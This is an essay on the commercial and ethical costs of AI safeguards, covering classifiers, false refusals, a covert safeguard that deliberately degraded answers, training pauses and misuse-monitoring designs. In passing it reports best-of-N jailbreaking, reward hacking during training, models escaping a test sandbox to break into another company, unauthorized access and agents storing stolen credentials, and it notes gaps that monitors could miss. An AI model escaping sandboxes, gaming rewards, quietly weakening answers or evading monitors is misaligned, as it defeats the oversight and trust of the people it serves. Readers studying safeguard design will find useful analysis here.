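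Safeguards also hindered security work, and the problem soon grew. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

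Anthropic had found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its customers put up with more false refusals so that Fable would withhold something they could get from a competitor. Anthropic had little choice by then, with its model offline and the government involved, so the added refusals were not wholly self-imposed.

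### The hidden safeguard

Unlike the classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, Fable's safeguard against frontier AI development originally did not notify users when it intervened. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure for training a large model, for example, Fable would give a deliberately worse answer. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

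AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the suspicion that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

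About a day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. The revised system card, dated June 11, describes an ordinary fallback to Opus. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The safeguard affected very few requests, but its secrecy gave researchers reason to doubt other answers too. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model normally concludes that the question was hard or the idea was bad. If a hidden safeguard may have weakened the answer, the researcher can't rely on either conclusion, and even those whose work was never affected can't tell that it wasn't. A visible refusal is less damaging because the customer can at least take the question elsewhere.

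It is also doubtful how much of an ethical sacrifice this restriction was. Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. But its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and even a company with no ethical concerns would have good reason to keep its best tool from its rivals. Howard's complaint is persuasive here. Anthropic lost some goodwill, and perhaps some sales, but the restriction also protected its lead.

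### What the testers could measure

Independent test scores help buyers choose between models, and Fable's safeguards made the scores hard to interpret. Testers had to decide whether they were measuring Fable or the mixture of Fable and Opus that customers received. They did not have access to Mythos 5, the version without some of the safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic now kept prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions private.

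On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable a score of 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56%, and Fable fell from second place to 94th. The difference of about 38 points can only come from questions that Fable refused and Opus, an older model, then answered correctly.

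Across a broader range of work, the safeguards reduced performance only slightly. Vals AI's overall index fell from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, and Artificial Analysis ranked the mixture first among all models. In Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards roughly doubled the small lead that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had over Fable. On the tasks that Fable completed without fallback, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the diverted tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%.

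### Later refinements

Two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions and in clinical and educational uses. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

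More precise classifiers reduce false refusals, but a more capable model can need broader safeguards that offset this gain. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But the new model was also better at hacking, so the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates there. In the cheaper Opus line, Opus 5 did not fall back on biology questions at all, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was more capable in biology and acquired classifiers similar to Fable's.

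### Removing knowledge from the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or other checks. A company that publishes weights therefore has to build its safeguards into the model itself, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

In a hypothetical case, a company removes material about cyberattacks from its training data, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test where it would otherwise have scored 90%. The drop is partly the safeguard working as the company intended, but it is also a loss for security teams, who use the same skills as attackers to test their own defences.

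Filtering also affects all users equally. A developer can switch off a classifier for a customer it has vetted, but it cannot give that customer knowledge the model never acquired. Filtering by itself does not flag harmless requests by mistake, because it involves no classifier. But it may not add much safety, because a model that scores 80% is still good at hacking.

Companies can both limit what a model is trained on and add classifiers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Anthropic also gave the model classifiers. On cybersecurity tasks, Opus 5 fell back less often than Fable 5.

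### Costs that engineering can shrink and costs that it cannot

Many of the losses described so far come from flawed methods that can be improved. Companies can replace training that wrecks a model's ability to follow instructions, and they can retrain a classifier that mistakes a question about cholesterol for one about a weapons programme. They have a strong commercial reason to fix such faults, and the biology update shows that they can sometimes do so within months, though a rival may win customers in the meantime.

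Other losses follow from the decision to refuse a use, and better engineering does not recover them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask for help with such work in exactly the same words, and no classifier can distinguish them by the words alone.

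Anthropic defines a false positive as the blocking of a use that the classifier was not intended to block. Its figures therefore leave out requests like the pharmacologist's, which is legitimate but which Anthropic does intend to block. Under this definition, a company could have no false positives and still refuse legitimate requests from a whole profession.

Suppose the illustrative service from earlier had a perfect classifier, which flags exactly what the company wants to refuse. If the company refuses only dangerous requests, the classifier flags 10,000 a day. If the company refuses every request in a sensitive field, and those make up 1 in 200 of all requests, the classifier flags 500,000 a day. That is as many as the crude classifier flagged by mistake, though all of these flags are correct under the company's policy.

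Information about the customer can reduce this second kind of loss where the wording of a request cannot. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for models with looser safeguards. A verified pharmacologist gets most of the help back, but has to apply and wait first. The programmes do not cover every model, and as of the autumn the cybersecurity programme did not include Opus 5.5. A student, a hobbyist or a two-person start-up may also find it hard to prove good intentions to a company that does not know them.

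Verification does not help when the company objects to the use itself. When someone asks Fable to help design a chip for training frontier models, Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model, even if the person is who they claim to be.

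## How a rival can gain when another firm holds back

When Fable hands a chip designer over to a weaker model, the designer can take the same question to another company. That company gains a customer only if its model is good enough and it has spare computing power. The cautious firm is worse off immediately, even if no competitor gains.

### Four routes and what they require

A rival can take the customers another firm refuses, sell the same product without the constraint, use the time a cautious firm spends waiting, or use that firm's published safety work without paying for it.

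A rival needs a close substitute to take customers that another firm refuses, as other developers could when Anthropic turned down two military uses of Claude. The business market has several. Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, tracks what share of its customers pay each AI developer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, Anthropic quadrupled its share in a year and passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, wrote that the pace of development "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness".

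Many of these buyers would not have to switch companies, because they already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6% therefore paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. When Claude refuses a request from one of them, an employee can try ChatGPT right away.

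Larger companies may be harder to persuade to switch suppliers. Some investors told Reuters that replacing an established supplier at a large company takes time, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Ramp's index leaves out big enterprises that manage their spending through other providers, as Сизов notes in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026).

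The rival also needs spare capacity. Running AI models takes scarce chips, and a developer already at its limit can take on another firm's customers only by slowing its service or raising prices. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok, has an "immense compute advantage", and the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. A shortage doesn't always prevent growth, though. Claude's users were complaining about outages and declining quality in the spring, just as Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

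A rival can win customers from a cautious firm by selling the same product without the constraint. For example, OpenAI offers businesses zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts or answers, while Anthropic requires 30 days' storage for its most capable models. Business Today quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success".

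A rival gains this way only if buyers notice the constraint. A company's lawyers will read a clause about stored data, and a programmer notices a refusal at once. But no customer could have noticed when Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February, after the model began to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic disclosed this six months later, and a rival could hardly have advertised that it had not discarded any training.

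For a rival to gain, the constraint also has to last. Fable's hidden limits on AI research annoyed the people a competitor would want to win over, and Futurism quotes one group's complaint that Anthropic's filters were already catching the group's work on running models on graphics chips. Anthropic stopped hiding the limits before anyone could build a sales campaign on the secrecy, but a rival could still use the refusals themselves as a selling point.

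A limit that a careful firm can drop overnight gives competitors little to exploit, but outsiders also have little reason to rely on it. If the firm binds itself, for instance by writing the limit into contracts, its promise becomes more believable, but competitors have longer to build a business around what the firm won't do.

To gain from a cautious firm's delay, a rival needs a product that is nearly ready and some way to keep its new customers once the other firm returns. Anthropic described this kind of gain in June 2026, when it argued that a pause by a single company would be easy to arrange but would mainly change who leads. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers to agree on when a pause should start and end, and on who would oversee it.

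Published safety work can also help competitors that did not pay for it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Experts estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, where it found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic also strengthened its test environments and built simulations from the details OpenAI had published.

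Economists call it free riding when a rival benefits from safety research that another firm paid for, but this seems the least worrying of the four routes. A firm that publishes its safety research usually wants others to use it, and they still have to pay to put it into practice. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A rival that copies the design avoids the cost of the research but still has to pay for that computing power. If it ignores the design, it avoids both costs, but its gain then comes from its own carelessness rather than from OpenAI's work.

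### The arithmetic of displacement

A rival's gain also reduces the good that a refusal does. Suppose that each sale a firm refuses would have done harm *h*. A share *d* of those sales goes to a rival instead, and each of the rival's sales does harm *k*. Then

net harm avoided per refusal = *h* − *dk*.

Economists call *d* the diversion ratio, the share of one firm's lost sales that goes to a given rival. Suppose *d* is 0.8, and of every 1,000 refused buyers, 800 go to the rival and 200 buy nothing. If each refused sale would have done 1 unit of harm, the resulting harm depends on the rival's product as follows.

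| Harm per rival sale (*k*) | Harm the rival's 800 sales do | Net harm avoided by 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,200 | −200 |

If four-fifths of the buyers a firm refuses go to a rival whose product is equally harmful, the refusals prevent a fifth of the harm. If the rival's product is 1.25 times as harmful, the refusals prevent none, and above that ratio they increase the total harm. In general, a refusal reduces harm only while *k*/*h* is below 1/*d*, where *k* is the harm from the rival's product, *h* is the harm from the firm's own, and *d* is the share of refused buyers who go to the rival. If half the buyers would give up, a refusal increases harm only when the rival's product is more than twice as harmful. If every buyer would go to the rival, a refusal increases harm whenever the rival's product is more harmful than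 the firm's.

With several rivals, the harm done by each has to come off:

net harm avoided = *h* − (*d*₁*k*₁ + *d*₂*k*₂ + …).

Suppose half the refused buyers go to an equally careful company, and another 30% go to a careless one whose product does 1.5 times the harm. Rivals still serve 80% of the buyers, but the share of harm avoided falls from 0.2 to 0.05, or 1 − (0.5 + 0.45). A firm deciding whether to refuse a customer therefore needs to know which other companies would serve that customer.

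If each sale earns a profit of *m* for whichever firm makes it, the cautious firm loses *m* per refusal and the rival gains an average of *dm*, where *d* is the share of refused sales that go to the rival. The gap between their profits widens by (1 + *d*)*m*. With *d* at 0.8, a firm that gives up $1 of profit falls $1.80 further behind its rival. If the two firms' products are equally harmful, the refusal prevents only a fifth of the harm the firm hoped to prevent.

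Nobody has published a good estimate of *d* for AI. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June is an imperfect natural experiment. It forced every Fable customer to switch at once, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its other models, apart from Mythos 5, would stay available, so many customers could have moved to Opus instead of a rival. Fallback has the same effect on a smaller scale, because rivals don't gain a customer who accepts an answer from Opus.

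### "If I don't, someone else will"

When *d* is 1 and *k* equals *h*, the formula gives zero, and the refusal seems pointless. Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most people tend not to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously when they consider actual cases. But the argument is very hard to challenge for anyone who thinks moral decisions should rest mainly or wholly on their consequences.

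Glover distinguished the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Troubled by this, they switch to taking one bean each from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a share of the total harm, even if nobody could perceive that share.

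That is a good answer to an AI company that excuses itself because its own product erodes public trust only slightly. It doesn't answer a company that could be replaced at once. Each bandit leaves the village with 100 fewer beans, whereas a replaceable company can say that the same harm would have happened without it.

Bernard Williams gave a different answer in *Utilitarianism for and against*. His example is George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, a colleague with no scruples will take the job and pursue it with more zeal. Here *d* is 1 and *k* is greater than *h*, so the formula implies that George should accept. Williams doubted that this was right. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a theory that requires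 them to abandon their deepest commitments whenever the totals favor it attacks their integrity.

Like George, Suleyman declined to build an erotic chatbot even though he conceded that other companies would. The people who would have to do the work can have integrity in Williams's sense, though it is less clear that a company can. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its training that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But George's integrity does not help the victims if his colleague's work on the weapons does more damage than his own would have, and a company that appeals to integrity should not also claim to have prevented the harm.

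An appeal to precedent does challenge the calculation, because precedent lowers *d*. Glover thought that acts of moral independence help create a climate in which others feel less pressure to conform. If a refusal persuades enough other sellers that *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then with equally harmful products the harm avoided doubles, from a fifth to two fifths. AI companies sometimes follow each other. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after it was published. However, copying a written policy costs a company less than giving up a contract, and less scrupulous sellers can also learn from a public refusal where to find a customer.

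Another reason to distrust the replacement argument, even where it is sound, is that people might use it to excuse terrible behaviour. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), describe this worry and the suggestion in Glover's paper that the argument might be better kept secret. A company cannot keep it from those tempted to misuse it, because the executives who estimate *d* profit if the estimate is high. They would do well to have someone else estimate it.

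Delay gives the most concrete answer. Even if someone else will certainly do it, they may need time. Suppose a product does harm at a steady rate for *L* months, until a remedy arrives on a date that does not depend on the product's launch. If a refusal delays the rival's version by *T* months, then

net harm avoided = *h* − *dk*(1 − *T*/*L*).

When the two products are equally harmful, the least favourable case is that every buyer goes to the rival. Even then, if the remedy is 24 months away and the refusal delays the harm by 3 months, it avoids an eighth of the harm. If 80% of buyers go to the rival (*d* = 0.8), it avoids three tenths, compared with a fifth without the delay. But if people start work on the remedy only after they have seen the product, the whole period of harm moves three months later. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model in 2022 raises this problem.

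### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei kept the model inside the company for more safety testing because he feared that a release would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The company had spent the year preparing its stronger model, GPT-4, but it was able to move quickly by building the chatbot on GPT-3.5, which it already had. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun.

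According to NDTV, Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic's delay had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably given away the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo says it likely cost the company billions of dollars. ChatGPT has kept its advantage with the public, and Fortune noted in a later profile of Amodei that Claude still lacked the same brand recognition.

Of the delays considered here, this one is the most likely to have given a rival a lasting gain, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from those three months. If Anthropic had launched first, it might have failed to keep up with demand. OpenAI had more money, and a free product that people enjoyed would probably have done well even if it had launched second. OpenAI's early lead also did not carry over to every market, since Anthropic overtook it among Ramp's businesses less than four years later.

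Amodei believes that "probably the world gained a few months" from holding Claude back. The delay helped if safety researchers used those months well. But Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers of AI, so an earlier chatbot might have alerted them sooner. When Perrigo asked whether the decision was right, Amodei said he suspected so, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

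### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic gave up less with Mythos Preview because it restricted access to the model instead of withholding it entirely. According to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, many of its selected partners were already using the model in April under a security programme called Project Glasswing. The public did not get Fable 5 until June.

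OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and The Decoder reports that the company raised its prices by up to 92% with that model. A rival can gain by charging more because the strongest alternative is not for sale. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also cost considerably more than its predecessor, so prices may have been rising for other reasons.

The customer figures show no gain for OpenAI. It lost its lead among Ramp's businesses that spring, and by July Anthropic was ahead by nearly 44% to nearly 40%, even though Anthropic may have given up much of its lead in capability, as Amodei says.

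The effect is hard to trace further because the US government intervened only three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic withdrew it until July. OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic later in the summer, but Kharazian attributed this to a good new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to Fable's price and data rules. Neither explanation involves the months in which Anthropic kept Mythos from the public.

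### OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026

OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

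Anthropic revealed on August 31 that it too had paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. Anthropic had at first appeared to have kept going, having said four days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. It had also left its reinforcement learning environments unchanged for about a month in the spring while it repaired the system, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

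Both companies paused some training, but OpenAI paused more. It stopped a whole stage of training on its newest models, while Anthropic stopped only the riskier parts of that stage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both companies as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable model.

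OpenAI kept its customers. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the model soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in more than two and a half years. Anthropic felt the pressure and considered releasing a new model in response.

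The pause may still have set OpenAI back, since it might otherwise have released Astra sooner, or followed it sooner with something better. But two weeks is a short time in a market where, as The Standard reports, investors expect the lead to change hands repeatedly. Nothing in the sales figures suggests that Anthropic made a lasting gain.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, having planned to release it in October. The timing was poor because the company was about to hold its annual developer conference, where, Rai notes, it has previously unveiled products for programmers.

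Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic can hardly have prepared a launch in a few hours, so the timing was probably a coincidence, though it helped the company. OpenAI lost its release date but not all the work behind the release, because it kept the underlying model and planned to train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

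If a rival gained from the missing model, the gain should begin to appear in October. That month, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI stayed flat at 40.6%, while the share paying Anthropic rose from 43.7% to 44.8%. That would fit a small gain for Anthropic, but its share had already been close to 44% in July. Spending on OpenAI's models also grew faster in October, by 2.1% compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

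SpaceXAI gained the most, rising 2.2 points. Kharazian attributes the gain to its coding product and a popular agent, and does not mention the gap in OpenAI's range. There is no particular reason to think that some of SpaceXAI's new customers were waiting for GPT-6.1, though one month of data cannot rule it out. It is also unclear from the figures whether GPT-6.1, which tended to exceed its instructions, would have sold well.

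### Anthropic's delay to its next model

It is too early to tell whether a rival will gain from the delay that Amodei described in his November 30 essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but not nearly all of it.

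When a company holds back a finished model, it loses sales immediately but can release the model later. When it delays pretraining, it loses no sales at first, but it has no finished model to release when the loss comes. Anthropic can keep selling its current models through the winter, and its customers will not miss the new one until the date they could have bought it. Any gain for a competitor will therefore be hard to detect until well after training begins. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's security by January.

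## A data retention rule that a rival sold against

Anthropic's delays had little visible effect on its rivals' sales figures. Its data retention rule gave OpenAI a more direct opportunity to compete, because OpenAI could offer the same customers a contract without the rule.

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model of similar ability. Subscribers to its consumer plans noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses whose contracts promised zero data retention could keep using older Claude models on those terms, but they had to accept storage to use the new ones.

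### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when a monitor compares many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation succeeds independently with probability *q*, then

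chance that at least one of *N* variations succeeds = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

With *q* at 0.5% and 500 variations, the attacker has a 92% chance of success. A count of blocked requests would expose a crude attack of this kind, even if the company stored no text. The count would not help against an attacker whose requests all look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

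An invented example shows how much a monitor gains by remembering. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that questions like Houze's make up 20% of an attacker's requests but 1% of everyone else's. One such question multiplies the odds of an attacker by 20, to about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to act on. If five of an account's ten requests are of this kind, the odds become

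(1/100,000) × (0.20/0.01)⁵ × (0.80/0.99)⁵ ≈ 11,

or 11 to 1 in favour of an attacker. The last factor covers the five ordinary requests, which count slightly in the account's favour. A monitor that discards each request after checking it goes back to 1 in 100,000 every time.

The calculation assumes requests are independent, but in practice they aren't. A company's own security staff may ask such questions all day, so someone still has to review what a flagged account was doing. Under the June rule, that person worked for Anthropic. The company said its employees could not read stored conversations by default, that a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. It deleted the rest after 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even for a customer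 with zero data retention.

In September, Anthropic documented an attack of the kind it had in mind, aimed at about 50 organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes how one AI agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why customers objected

Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to August 14, two months after the rule took effect. Customers had already complained on social media by then, but the warning about competitors came five days before OpenAI announced its alternative.

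A stored copy of its data causes problems for a bank, hospital or law firm even if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the problems such customers described. When a firm lets another supplier hold its data, it has to notify its own clients, amend contracts and satisfy its internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports, and they exclude Anthropic's reviewers, however trustworthy those reviewers are.

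Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's cloud had another reason to hesitate. At launch, Amazon told them in a post, quoted on Hacker News, that data stored under the rule would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary". Anthropic now says on its help page that the data stays with Amazon.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that storage would have violated the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR lets a company use a supplier to store personal data under certain conditions. Anthropic's own description is probably more accurate. It says that many regulated firms "found it difficult" to use models with data retention.

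Some executives also suspected that AI companies would learn from their data. In July Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that businesses give up knowledge as well as money when they use AI. Microsoft has its own AI to sell, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. But a promise not to train on data doesn't protect a customer if someone steals the stored data or a court demands it.

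### OpenAI's offer

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI told business customers that they could have the most advanced models without data retention. It did not name Anthropic, but said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that many organisations could not reconcile this with their obligations.

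OpenAI nevertheless agreed with Anthropic about the danger. It acknowledged that its existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, and that the most serious risks often appear only across several interactions. To address this, it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers.

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would hold the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
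2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives an alert that gives the category of the problem and its severity, without the text. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI some of them if it wants to appeal.

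OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. It keeps these images for human review.

"Zero data retention" therefore describes only what OpenAI keeps. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In OpenAI's main design, the customer stores that information.

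By November, OpenAI's developer documentation contained more conditions than the August post. Customers who use the new system must set up the storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention on particular models from particular customers, after written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff may read these logs only if the law requires it. In cases of severe risk, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and have employees read it. A technical white paper, which OpenAI had promised for September, covers the encrypted logs in an appendix.

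OpenAI thus reserved much the same power as Anthropic, but only over customers it has reason to worry about, while Anthropic had claimed it over everyone who used its best models. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and a business has to apply for an exemption. The two companies differed in how they treated customers who already had an exemption.

### Anthropic moves the storage

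A day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the 30 days of data themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* adds that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with customers in highly regulated industries, so OpenAI's post can't have prompted the work, though it may have hurried the announcement.

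Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. More than 100 customers helped design it, and Anthropic also consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials, and send what they find to the customer's security team. Wells Fargo said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

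The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to the customers' internal business applications, with some allowance for products built on Claude, and lets Anthropic withdraw it. Classifiers still checked these customers' requests as they arrived. But the exemption looks like a real concession to commercial pressure, because Anthropic temporarily gave up a form of monitoring that it had described two weeks earlier as "essential". Anthropic could argue that established businesses using Claude internally are unlikely attackers, but Anthropic itself warned in its announcement that criminals steal such businesses' credentials, and that the theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

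Anthropic opened the new system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it.

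The 30-day requirement therefore remains, but the storage has moved. As of December 4, the system was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic does not charge for it and expects the storage fees to be negligible compared with a customer's other cloud costs. Customers lose some functions, however. Anthropic's revised *API and data retention* notes that they cannot submit new jobs for batch processing, in which Claude works through a large set of requests at its own pace. They also need staff to handle the alerts.

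### What each design detects and reveals

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Patterns across requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the AI company sees after a flag | The full conversation | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring data, without the text |
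| Who reads the flagged text | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |

All three designs can catch an attacker who spreads a task over several sessions at one customer, but one who spreads it over several customers may be harder to catch when each customer stores its own records. Anthropic's June rule put much of that evidence in one place. With the other designs, an investigator at the AI company might see only a few mild alerts from unrelated customers, and neither company's announcement explains how it would connect them.

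False alarms are also harder to clear under OpenAI's system. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open the conversation and find, say, an authorised security test. OpenAI has to decide whether to restrict an account based only on a category and a severity, unless the customer volunteers the text. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false positives.

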